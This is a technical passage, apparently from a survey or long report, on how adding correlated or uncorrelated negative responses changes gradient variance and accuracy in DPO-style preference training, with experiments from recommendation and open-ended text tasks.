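| Near-duplicate negatives | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.625 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Positive varies against the negatives | 0.3 | −0.3 | 2.6 | 2.075 | 1.9 | 27% |
| Negatives are edits of the positive | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 85% |

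When $c = r$, the variance simplifies to $s^2(1-r)(1+1/K)$. One can think of each score gradient as the sum of a part shared by the whole group and an independent part. Subtracting the average negative gradient from the positive one cancels the shared part, which leaves the variance from the independent case multiplied by $1-r$. Going from one negative to four still removes 37.5% of the variance, but at $r = 0.3$ this is a reduction of $0.525s^2$ instead of $0.75s^2$.

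Extra negatives reduce variance less when they are near-duplicates of each other. With r = 0.5 and c = 0, four negatives remove only 19% of the variance, because their gradients mostly repeat the same noise and the positive's gradient doesn't share it.

A negative c adds noise at every K. It can only be so negative, because the mean of many uncorrelated negative gradients barely varies and so can't have a large covariance with the positive gradient. If K can grow without limit, c² can't exceed r.

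The last row shows that the limit of one half in the independent case does not hold in general. Suppose each negative is the positive with a different random error inserted, and its deviation is 0.7 times the positive's deviation plus an independent remainder. Then c is 0.7 and r is 0.7², or 0.49. The positive resembles each negative more than the negatives resemble one another, and averaging the negatives removes most of the noise, which is already small.

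### Where the correlation comes from

For a fixed prompt, c and r are both zero if the pipeline draws each response independently, even if the responses look alike. Similar responses have score gradients with similar averages, but the gradients are correlated only if something varies between draws of the group and affects several responses at once. For example, a generator might choose a different wrong plan for each group and use it for all the negatives in that group.

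The choice of prompt can also correlate the positive and negative gradients when the variance is taken over prompts as well as responses. Let $a_x$ be the average score gradient of the positives for prompt $x$, and $b_x$ that of the negatives. If changing the prompt shifts both by the same vector, the prompt's contribution to the variance cancels. Otherwise, the variance of $a_x-b_x$ across prompts remains, however many negatives there are. It comes from differences between the prompts' average gradients, not from error in estimating any one prompt's gradient, so only sampling more prompts can average it out.

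### The effective number of correlated negatives

The mean of K correlated negatives has the same variance as the mean of

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.5, four negatives count as 1.6 and sixteen as 1.9, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r = 2. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives the same formula for estimating an AI agent's average reward from several attempts that share the same bad luck.

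Unequal weights reduce the effective number of negatives further. If Q is the sum of the squared weights, the effective number is 1/(Q + r(1 − Q)). In the earlier example, four negatives with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 had an effective number of 1.9, which drops to 1.3 when r is 0.5.

The effective number of negatives reflects only the noise in the negatives, so it can understate how much extra negatives reduce the variance of the whole gradient. With r = 0.3, it never exceeds 3.3. But if the positive's gradient has the same correlation with the negatives' gradients, the shared noise cancels, and adding negatives still brings the variance of the whole gradient towards half its value with one negative.

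Image models offer some evidence that redundancy matters in practice. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (Ochieng, 2025) studies training that pulls two views of the same image together and pushes other images away. Its bound on the gradient contains a sampling term of one over the number of negatives, which correlated negatives inflate. Whitening, which rescales the image representations in a batch so that they spread evenly in all directions, reduced gradient variance by a factor of 1.37. These gradients are with respect to image representations, not language model parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Choosing a diverse set of negatives is another way to lower r.

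### A measured variance floor

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, measured how much of the variance several responses to one prompt can remove. They study supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and there are no negatives. For N prompts with K responses each, the variance of the average loss is exactly

$$\frac{V_x}{N}+\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

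where $V_x$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{y\mid x}$ the average variance between responses to the same prompt. The first term is a floor that extra responses can't lower.

The ratio of the two variances was estimated with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets. The correlation between two responses to the same prompt is $V_x/(V_x+V_{y\mid x})$, so the table's remaining columns can be calculated from the ratio.

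| Dataset | $V_{y\mid x}/V_x$ | Implied correlation | Removed by 4 responses | Removed by unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 0.48 | 39% | 52% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 0.57 | 32% | 43% |
| UltraFeedback (preferences) | 0.136 | 0.88 | 9% | 12% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 0.89 | 8% | 11% |

Training on two random responses per prompt instead of one lowered the loss on unseen reference answers by 10.1% on CodeContests and 2.6% on Gold, but by only 1.3% on UltraFeedback and 1.8% on Nectar. The datasets with the most variation between responses benefited most, although this is only four datasets, and Nectar benefited more than UltraFeedback despite having less variation.

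UltraFeedback and Nectar are also common sources of preference data, and extra negatives could still be useful there despite these figures. The figures describe the variance of a loss, a single number per response, and much of that variance arises because some prompts are harder than others. Supervised training keeps this variation, whereas DPO subtracts one response from another and cancels any prompt effect they share. Even if score gradients had r = c = 0.88, unlimited negatives would halve the variance of the difference, though that variance would start at only 0.24 s².

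### Correlation and inner product

Most published measurements concern the *inner product* of the two score gradients, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Dividing it by both lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It's easy to mistake this for c, but the covariance subtracts the means first:

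$$\operatorname{Cov}=\mathbb E\left[s(y^+)\cdot s(y^-)\right]-\mathbb E\left[s(y^+)\right]\cdot\mathbb E\left[s(y^-)\right]$$

In a model with two parameters, suppose the positive's score gradient is (10, 2) or (10, 0) with equal probability, and the negative's is independently (10, 0) or (10, −2), also with equal probability. The average cosine between them is 0.97, but c is zero because the two gradients are independent. The large first coordinate never varies, so it adds no noise, and it cancels in the difference. The difference has a mean of (0, 2) and a variance of 2.

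The opposite can also happen. Suppose that at the first training step the policy generates two independent responses to one prompt and a judge picks the better one. As explained earlier, the positive and negative then have opposite average score gradients, which we can call $m$ and $-m$. Their inner product still averages zero, because it doesn't depend on which response wins. The covariance is therefore $0-(-\|m\|^2)=\|m\|^2$. The judge has created a positive c between responses that the policy drew independently, with an average inner product of zero. (In a large model $\|m\|^2$ is probably small compared with $s^2$, so c would be small too. This argument is original.)

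### Gradient entanglement

The inner product matters for another reason: it affects whether training raises the probability of the positive at all. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the effect gradient entanglement. For a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+)\approx C\left(\|s(y^+)\|^2-s(y^+)\cdot s(y^-)\right)$$

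$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\approx C\left(s(y^+)\cdot s(y^-)-\|s(y^-)\|^2\right)$$

where C is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the DPO weight. The gap between them grows by $C\|s(y^+)-s(y^-)\|^2$, which is never negative. But the loss cares only about the gap, so both log-probabilities can fall, provided that the negative's falls further.

For example, let the positive's score gradient have length 3, the negative's length 5, and their cosine be 0.8. The inner product is 12, so the positive's log-probability changes by 9C − 12C = −3C and the negative's by 12C − 25C = −13C. Both responses become less likely, but the model's preference for the positive grows because the negative's log-probability falls further. With the lengths swapped, both log-probabilities would rise. The positive's log-probability rises and the negative's falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared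 lengths.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries. In their plots, the cosine between the positive's and negative's score gradients is roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for DPO and eight related losses. At a cosine of 0.85, a first-order calculation predicts that the positive loses probability whenever its gradient is less than 0.85 times as long as the negative's. Yuan and colleagues report that the negative often has the longer gradient. In the training runs they plot, the two log-probabilities rose and fell together, trending upward overall for Mistral and downward for Llama. Losses with an extra term that directly rewards raising the positive's probability did so consistently.

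Yuan and colleagues traced the high cosines to shared tokens by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine quickly fell below zero and the chosen response gained probability. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine was above zero and grew with the length of the shared ending, and the chosen response lost probability. For individual tokens, the cosine was negative for the contrasting words and close to 1 for some of the identical words. In the runs with shared endings, the first-order condition for the chosen response to lose probability wasn't met, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the approximation being loose. The trend fits their explanation better than the exact threshold does.

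Adding more negatives doesn't solve this problem. With equal weights, the average inner product between the positive gradient and the mean of the negative gradients is the same for every K. A larger K makes the change in the positive's probability more predictable but doesn't change its average. Under the softmax loss, the starting weight grows with K, so any initial drop in that probability is 1.6 times as large with four negatives as with one at the same learning rate.

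Entanglement also explains why lower variance doesn't always mean a better gradient. Learning depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal, which is the squared length of the average difference between the two gradients. Suppose an independent pair has a variance of 2 s² and a signal of 0.1 s². Replacing the negative with a lightly edited copy of the positive might raise c to 0.9 and cut the variance to 0.2 s². But if the two average gradients also become so similar that the signal drops to 0.005 s², the signal-to-noise ratio halves from 0.05 to 0.025.

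The earlier MC-PO experiments tested an extreme case of this. DPO did very badly when the negatives were made by swapping two tokens in the positive. Such close copies were clearly poor negatives, but nobody measured the variance in that run, so we can't separate the effect of noise from that of signal.

### What the measured signs mean

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative average cosine between gradients for different responses, which seems to contradict the values of 0.8 to 0.9. Ma, Shi and colleagues assume for their theory that these gradients are at right angles. They don't say how far below zero the average was, or which model and dataset they used to measure it.

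They also measure a different gradient. Their model gives each response a number called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The score gradient of a response is its logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Subtracting this average can greatly change the cosine between two responses' gradients, and even its sign. In a simple model from Yuan and colleagues, only the last layer learns and the probability is spread evenly over M one-token answers. The logit gradients are at right angles, but the score gradients have a cosine of −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five answers.

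The common vector cancels in $s(y^+)-s(y^-)$, so the DPO gradient is the same whichever kind of gradient one starts from. That vector can account for a large part of the cosine, so the cosine alone is a poor guide to the noise in the difference. The variance formula requires c, r and $s^2$ for the same kind of gradient, measured over repeated draws, and no published study appears to report them for DPO.

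In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the positive and negative parts of the gradient with the direction that makes the finished model's own answers more likely. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and used the finished models' answers to a different set of prompts. Early in training, the positive part of the update moved the model towards its final answers and the negative part moved it away. The two later swapped roles, which happened between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen.

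The negative part of an update points opposite to the negative response's score gradient. So when the positive and negative parts pull in opposite directions relative to the final answers, the two score gradients lie on the same side. Early on, both gradients pointed towards the final answers, and later both pointed away. This agrees with the large shared component in the TL;DR measurements, although two vectors can lie on the same side of a third and still have a negative cosine with each other.

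In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, the positive and negative parts of the gradient opposed each other throughout training and largely cancelled. The combined update barely moved the model towards the final answers, even though each part was sizeable. A part that pushes the model away from the final answers can still be useful. In DPO, the negative part did this early in training and the positive part did it late, yet removing either one at that stage lowered win rates.

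### Unequal weights on the two sides

Cancellation depends on giving the positive and the negatives the same total weight, which some methods deliberately avoid. Ma and colleagues point out that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely response. In the spider example, "Eight" has probability 0.60 and "Six" has 0.15, so a small change in the probability of "Six" affects the loss four times as much as an equal change for "Eight". They call this gradient imbalance and blame it for several weaknesses of DPO. The imbalance is per unit of probability, and the two sides still have equal weight per unit of log-probability, which is what score gradients measure.

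Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the positive's term by

$$\lambda=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

and the negative's by 1 − λ. For "Eight" against "Six", the weights are 0.79 and 0.21. If we treat them as fixed, the variance is

$$s^2\left[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2-2\lambda(1-\lambda)c\right]$$

With c = 0.5, the variance of the reweighted gradient is 0.50 s², twice the 0.25 s² when both weights are 0.5, because the noise shared by the positive and negative gradients no longer cancels.

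Balanced-DPO still did better than DPO in the reported tests. On the SafeRLHF dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score rose from −0.69 with DPO to 0.78 with Balanced-DPO, and its harm score improved from −1.94 to −4.13 (lower is better). On a second dataset, helpfulness barely changed, from 1.38 to 1.45, while the harm score improved from −2.98 to −3.81. These experiments are small and have no reported repeats, but they illustrate how a change in the average direction of training can matter more than a change in its noise.

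Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each score gradient by its own length instead. The inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1, so to first order the positive response can't lose probability and the negative response can't gain any.

### Creating helpful correlation on purpose

The difference between two quantities is less noisy when they are positively correlated, so one can try to increase their correlation. Simulation researchers have long done this by comparing two designs under the same random events, a technique called common random numbers.

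In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use correlation between estimates when training a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Computing a response's exact log-probability is impractical for such a model, so they estimate it by masking random parts of the response and averaging the results. DPO needs four of these estimates, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each of the positive and negative responses. They use the same random masks for both models on each response, which they call antithetic sampling. This correlates the two models' estimates for the same response, not the estimates for the positive and negative responses.

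For each response, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is

$$V_\theta+V_{\text{ref}}-2\rho\sqrt{V_\theta V_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $V_\theta$ and $V_{\text{ref}}$ are the variances of the estimates and $\rho$ is their correlation. This has the same form as the K = 1 case above, with ρ in place of c. With four masks per response, the effect was as follows.

| | Separate masks | Shared masks |
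|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated preference margin | 2183.7 | 2.2 |
| Gradient variance from the masks | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Arena-Hard (general questions) | 15.6 | 13.9 |

If the policy's and reference model's estimates have equal variances, a thousandfold reduction implies a correlation of about 0.999. A correlation this high is plausible because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

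The gradient variance fell only about fourfold. The reference model is frozen, and its estimate enters the gradient only through the DPO weight, so sharing masks can't cancel noise in the score gradients. Benchmark results were mixed, with a clear gain in code and a loss on Arena-Hard. Using more masks reduced noise more evenly. Going from one to eight lowered the gradient variance from 13.0 to 1.6 and raised the GSM8K score from 80.1 to 83.3, but took about eight times the computation.

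Sakib tests a similar idea in reinforcement learning for agents that use software tools. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but one attempt may fail because a tool broke while another succeeds because it didn't. *Paired rollouts* give every attempt in a group the same schedule of faults and grading errors, while the model's choices remain independent. This removes the variance that unequal faults and grading errors would add to the difference between two attempts' rewards, just as a shared part cancels when c = r.

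However, less noise in the rewards does not guarantee less noise in the gradient. In Sakib's counterexample, a model with one parameter makes eight attempts, and the grader marks each correct one as wrong with probability 0.1. Sharing the grading error lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the gradient variance 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. Separate errors usually affect only a few attempts and leave most of the gradient intact, whereas a shared error removes the gradient of the whole group. This adds a lot of variance when the attempts' score gradients line up and add to a large total. If the score gradients are at right angles and equally long, sharing the error reduces the variance in every group with at least two correct attempts.

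In a real model, the helpful case seems more common. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools, and measured gradient variance at eight checkpoints from two training runs. Pairing lowered the variance at every checkpoint, by 21 to 30% for grading errors and by 40 to 63% for tool faults.

The lower variance did not clearly speed up learning. With tool faults, paired training finished 5.1 percentage points higher on average in the noisy test, and higher for each of three seeds, but it missed Sakib's preregistered target for the learning curve. With grading errors, it missed that target too, and the difference in average validation performance over training was 0.003 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.033). Reducing gradient variance by a fifth or more thus had no detectable effect on learning, and going from one to two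 independent negatives would reduce variance by only a quarter.

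## Recommendation models trained with 1 to 19 negatives

Researchers have tried larger values of K in recommendation than in most other uses of DPO, because any item the user didn't choose can serve as a negative and each response is just a title, a few tokens long. LastFM, a dataset of music listening histories, contains 4,606 artists from which to draw negatives.

Most of the experiments below use the same kind of test. The prompt gives a language model the titles in a user's history and a list of candidates, which contains the correct next item and about twenty random items the user never chose. The model has to write the correct title. *HitRatio@1* is the share of test cases it gets right, and random guessing would score about 0.05.

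### Unchosen items the user would have liked

A user who never played an artist may dislike the music or may never have heard of it. *A Topology-Aware Positive Sample Set Construction and Feature Optimization Method* (2026) divides unchosen items into true negatives, which don't interest the user, and false negatives, which the user would like but hasn't come across. Training lowers the probability of both kinds of item.

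If 2% of unchosen items are false negatives, a group of 15 random negatives has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 19 has a 32% chance. The average share of false negatives is still 2%, so a loss that pushes equally on all negatives wastes the same fraction of its push at any K. False negatives affect the softmax loss more, because it pushes hardest on negatives with a high implicit reward, and an item the user would have liked is more likely to have one.

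Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, looked for signs of this problem in a recommender that combines item identities, images and text. They used one negative at a time and varied how they picked it. Always taking the highest-scoring wrong item was only slightly better than taking a random one. Drawing at random from the 50 highest-scoring wrong items worked best. They suggest that the top "wrong" item is often one the user would like, and that always selecting it penalises it repeatedly. This is plausible, but shopping histories don't label false negatives, so they could only infer the cause from the ranking scores.

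### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on LastFM using the softmax loss, which they call S-DPO, with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 negatives. They reported that accuracy kept improving throughout this range, and they stopped at 15 for lack of time and computing power. They also compared three ways of training on three datasets:

| HitRatio@1 | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
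|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 0.634 | 0.495 | 0.638 |
| DPO, three pairs per prompt | 0.641 | 0.495 | 0.663 |
| Softmax loss, three negatives | 0.648 | 0.526 | 0.666 |

The softmax loss takes less compute than three separate pairs because it processes the positive only once, so the model runs on four responses per prompt instead of six. It was also slightly more accurate on LastFM and Goodreads. Its advantage on MovieLens looks larger, but it is a difference of three test cases (50 correct answers out of 95, compared with 47).

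Chen and colleagues also compared three negatives with eight on LastFM and MovieLens, using three other base models. Eight did better in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, and tied in the sixth. But on LastFM, preference training didn't improve Mistral 7B, even with eight negatives. The model scored 0.783 after imitation training alone and 0.742 after DPO. With the softmax loss, it scored 0.768 using three negatives and 0.782 using eight.

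All of these preference runs used the same learning rate, so the softmax loss's larger updates at high K could have caused some of the improvement.

Bai and colleagues tested their group-mean method, DMPO, in the same year. Its accuracy levelled off at three to five negatives, which at the time looked like ordinary diminishing returns.

### Borrowing negatives from other users

Scoring many negatives takes a lot of computation, even when they are short titles, because the model has to process each one after the user's history. If a batch has n users with k negatives each, evaluating every negative for every user takes n²k calculations. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, avoid this with a method called NAPO. When one user borrows a negative from another, NAPO reuses the log-probability already computed for the other user. A small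 conventional recommender first compares the users' histories, so that only similar users share negatives. Each user borrows from ten others, which turns three sampled negatives into 33.

NAPO also drops the reference model and requires the positive to score higher than the negatives by a margin. The margin increases with the small recommender's confidence that the batch's negatives are true negatives, to guard against false negatives.

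When Ding and colleagues added negative sharing between users to the softmax loss, HitRatio@1 rose from 0.645 to 0.686 on LastFM and from 0.666 to 0.741 on Goodreads. Their full method, NAPO, reached 0.696 and 0.746. With one sampled negative per user, or 11 after sharing, NAPO beat the softmax loss with 15 sampled negatives. Adding more negatives brought little further gain. Accuracy stopped improving by 33 negatives and then fluctuated, although the method could handle up to 209. Sharing across too large a fraction of the batch lowered accuracy, probably because negatives from less similar users were less relevant.

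Sharing negatives adds no new draws to the batch, so 33 is the wrong number of independent negatives to use in the variance formula. A borrowed log-probability belongs to another user's prompt, so its gradient changes what the model recommends to that user, whose own loss already contains the same term. Sharing only changes how much weight each existing draw gets. The gain must come from that change in weights or from the larger total weight.

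### Accuracy that falls as negatives are added

DynamicPO (2026) found that accuracy can fall as the number of negatives, K, grows, even though the training loss keeps going down. It calls this effect *preference optimisation collapse*. Its main experiments train Llama 2 7B with β = 1 and 15 negatives on LastFM, Goodreads and Steam, a dataset of video games. Its scaling curves use LastFM with up to 19 negatives and compare three losses: DMPO's group mean, the softmax loss and MPPO, which works with likelihoods instead of log-probabilities.

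With DMPO, HitRatio@1 rose from 0.6218 with one negative to 0.6332 with three, then dropped to 0.5847 with fifteen. It recovered slightly to 0.5936 with nineteen. MPPO peaked at five negatives and stayed close to its peak at eight before declining. The softmax loss rose from 0.6389 with one negative to 0.6754 with nineteen, with no sign of collapse.

| Loss | Best score without DynamicPO | 15 negatives | 19 negatives | 19 negatives with DynamicPO |
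|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (DMPO) | 0.6332 (K = 3) | 0.5847 | 0.5936 | 0.6854 |
| MPPO | 0.6922 (K = 5) | 0.6745 | 0.6649 | 0.7010 |
| Softmax (S-DPO) | 0.6754 (K = 19) | 0.6677 | 0.6754 | 0.6842 |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. With one negative (K = 1), the group-mean and softmax losses are both identical to DPO, so their scores should agree, but they differ by 1.7 points. MPPO with fifteen negatives scored 0.6597 on one type of GPU and 0.6745 on another. The scores with five decimals are all multiples of 1/2,495, which implies 2,495 test cases and a standard error of about one point.

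DMPO's initial gain of 1.1 points could therefore be noise, but its later drop of 4.9 points is hard to explain as noise. The softmax loss's gain of 3.7 points is also fairly convincing. MPPO's decline of 2.7 points is less certain, although the high scores at both five and eight negatives make it more believable.

### How easy negatives drown out hard ones

Most random negatives are easy, meaning that after a little training the model already gives them a much lower implicit reward than the positive. A few hard ones remain close to the positive, near what DynamicPO calls the decision boundary, and whether the model picks the right title depends on these. As K grows, the easy negatives contribute a growing share of the summed gradient, and the hard ones contribute too little to correct the ranking.

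Suppose that the positive and one hard negative both have an implicit reward of 0, so the model can't yet tell them apart, and all the other negatives have −4. The "push" in the table is the downward weight on the hard negative's score gradient.

| Negatives | Group-mean loss | Group-mean push | Softmax loss | Softmax push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the hard one) | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
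| 3 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.71 | 0.491 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.73 | 0.482 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.443 |

The group-mean loss compares the positive with the average negative. With fifteen negatives that average is −3.73, so the positive appears to score well above the negatives and the total weight on the gradient falls to 0.023. The loss divides this weight equally among the negatives, so the hard negative gets only a fifteenth of it. The optimiser Adam can compensate for gradients that are small overall, but it can't restore the hard negative's share or identify which prompts still need work. If the hard negative were at −4 like the rest, the total weight would be 0.018, so the unsolved prompt gets only 1.3 times the weight of a solved one.

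For the same reason, the training loss can keep falling while the ranking stays wrong. If training lowers the fourteen easy negatives from −4 to −8 and leaves the hard one unchanged, the group-mean loss drops from 0.024 to 0.0006, but the model is still as likely as before to rank the wrong title above the right one.

The softmax loss adds up exponentials instead. The hard negative contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum and each easy one contributes $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, so fourteen easy negatives together add about a quarter as much as the hard one. The hard negative receives 80% of the downward push, compared with 7% under the group mean. While any negative is level with the positive, the softmax loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, however far the easy ones drop.

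MPPO lies somewhere in between. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MPPO*, score a response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which we can call $p$. The version they recommend has the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(Kp^+-\sum_{j=1}^K p_j^-\Big)$$

The gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so unlikely negatives get small gradients, which favours the hard negatives. But the margin inside the sigmoid is a sum over all the negatives. If the positive and one hard negative both have $p=0.5$ and the others have 0.1, the margin is 1.6 with five negatives and 7.2 with nineteen. The factor in front of the gradient drops from 0.17 to 0.0007, so the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. If the DynamicPO comparison used this version, that would fit MPPO's later and milder decline.

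### Training on the negatives near the boundary

During training, DynamicPO groups each prompt's negatives into clusters and uses only those near the boundary in the loss, on average 3.4 of the 15. It then adjusts β for each example according to how close the selected negatives are to the positive in likelihood. The method adds less than 1% to training time.

With fifteen negatives, DynamicPO raised DMPO's HitRatio@1 from 0.585 to 0.666 on LastFM, from 0.535 to 0.673 on Goodreads and from 0.638 to 0.699 on Steam. It also raised the LastFM score with other base models, from 0.623 to 0.733 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.589 to 0.643 for Qwen2.5 7B.

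Other measurements support the proposed mechanism. Late in training, the positive had a higher implicit reward than all its negatives in 42.8% of cases with DMPO and 70.5% with DynamicPO. Adjusting β without the selection step gave a LastFM score of 0.588, about the same as plain DMPO. Selection with a fixed β gave 0.659, so selection accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Even a crude rule that keeps the three most likely negatives scored 0.649.

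The softmax loss gained much less from DynamicPO. With fifteen negatives, its scores rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on the three datasets, as one would expect if the softmax weights already do most of the selecting. With nineteen negatives and DynamicPO, however, MPPO scored higher than the softmax loss (0.701 against 0.684).

Selecting items near the boundary should increase the share of false negatives in training, because the user is most likely to have enjoyed those items. Accuracy still rose, which suggests that on these datasets the useful hard negatives helped more than the false ones hurt. The test can't confirm this, because its wrong candidates are also unchosen items, so it too counts an item the user would have enjoyed as a wrong answer.

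### Where the variance formula fits

Based on the factor 1 + 1/K, going from one independent negative to three gives 70% of the variance reduction of going from one to nineteen. If gradient noise were the main obstacle, accuracy should rise quickly as the first few negatives are added and then level off.

The softmax results and DMPO's first few data points are roughly compatible with this prediction. The softmax loss gained 0.8 points between fifteen and nineteen negatives, where the variance falls by only about 1%, but that gain is within the noise.

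The formula can't explain a collapse, because a less noisy estimate of a useful gradient shouldn't steadily make the model worse. The average gradient must itself have changed with K. In the earlier example, if ordinary DPO draws one of the fifteen negatives at random, it draws the hard one a fifteenth of the time and pushes with a weight of 0.5, so the average push is 0.033. The group-mean loss with all fifteen negatives has a push of 0.0016, about 21 times less. DPO's weight depends on how hard each pair is, and averaging the rewards before applying the sigmoid loses that information.

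The all-pairs loss applies the sigmoid to each pair separately, so its push on the hard negative is 0.5/15 = 0.033, the same as the average under DPO. For this loss, extra random negatives only reduce the noise and leave the average gradient unchanged, as in the variance argument. The softmax loss also changes the average gradient, but towards the hard negatives.

The formula thus assumes that every negative is a sample of the same useful quantity and that the loss averages these samples without changing what it estimates. These assumptions are reasonable for the first training step, when all implicit rewards are zero. Later in training, a hard negative provides information about the ranking that fourteen easy ones don't, but the formula counts all fifteen equally.

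Chen and colleagues' comparison of one pair with three pairs per prompt is the closest thing to a clean test in recommendation. The additional pairs raised HitRatio@1 by 0.7 points on LastFM and 2.5 on Goodreads, and made no difference on MovieLens. The three-pair runs also took more training steps, so lower variance may not explain the whole gain.

### Whether the results carry over to open-ended text

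Xie and colleagues developed MPPO for general text, not for recommendation, and tested it there first. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, using the best of the four responses to each prompt as the positive. Two sets of test questions, both graded by GPT-4, gave these results:

| Training loss | MT-Bench (score out of 10) | Arena-Hard (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| MPPO, one random negative | 5.96 | 19.1 |
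| MPPO, three negatives in one comparison | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| MPPO, three separate comparisons | 5.84 | 5.1 |

Three negatives were a little better than one when the loss combined them, and much worse on Arena-Hard when it compared each one separately. Theory doesn't explain this drop, because three separate comparisons have the same average gradient as one random comparison, up to a constant factor, with less noise. Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it's hard to know how reliable the result is. The difference between the two ways of using three negatives was far larger than the difference between one negative and three.

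The algebra behind the collapse applies to any kind of response. If a group-mean loss on text includes one subtly wrong answer and fourteen obviously bad ones, it will also do little to penalise the subtle one. This may happen less often with text, because several answers from one capable model tend to be closer in quality than random catalogue items, which are mostly easy negatives. Text pipelines also seldom use fifteen negatives, and DMPO still did slightly better with three than with one. A pipeline that takes its negatives from a much weaker model would be closer to the recommendation case.

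False negatives probably also differ between recommendation and language tasks. Huang and colleagues describe rejected responses in language tasks as strictly undesirable, in contrast to recommendation. This is true of a wrong answer to a sum, but a response that came second in a comparison may be perfectly good. Lowering its probability is much like lowering the probability of a song the user would have enjoyed.

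The recommendation test is also narrower than writing. The model picks one short title from a list of about twenty, so fifteen or nineteen negatives can cover most of the wrong options. An open-ended prompt has far too many possible bad answers for any set of rejected responses to cover. DynamicPO leaves text to future work, and it gives a reason for caution about transfer, since a method of adjusting β that other researchers had designed for text made its recommendation models worse.

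## Language models trained with 2 to 16 responses per prompt

Text datasets usually have only a handful of responses per open-ended prompt, because each response has to be generated in full and judged. Gupta and colleagues used more, training models on up to eight responses per prompt, and Leng and colleagues used up to sixteen. Both report better results than DPO on a single pair. In both cases, however, the larger sets of responses had more positives as well as more negatives, so the gains can't be credited to the negatives alone.

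### MPO and its ablation

Gupta and colleagues' method, MPO, uses the set-level loss. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on example conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. They treated responses that scored above the prompt's average as positives and the rest as negatives. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

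They also tried other ways of using the same four responses. The variance column below comes from the earlier formulas for independent responses with equal variance, scaled so that the upward push totals 1.

| Training | Predicted variance | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair | 2 s² | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
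| DPO on all six pairs | 1.25 s² | 14.9 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| Softmax, best against the other three | 1.33 s² | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Set-level, several on both sides | 1 to 1.33 s² | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The third row comes closest to testing extra negatives, because it uses one positive and three negatives. Compared with DPO, it scored 1.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral and 0.4 points higher with Llama. On Arena-Hard it scored 2.6 points lower with both. The standard errors that Gupta and colleagues give for related AlpacaEval 2 results are about 1.4 points, so the first two differences could easily be noise. MPO's own gains of 1.8 and 1.5 points aren't much larger, and on Arena-Hard it did about as well as DPO.

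All three alternatives should have less gradient noise than DPO, yet only the set-level loss did better on both models. The way DPO's single pair was chosen may explain this. Gupta and colleagues say the standard practice is to pair the best response with the worst. If their DPO run did this, the softmax run added two middling responses to the negatives, so its average contrast was weaker as well as less noisy.

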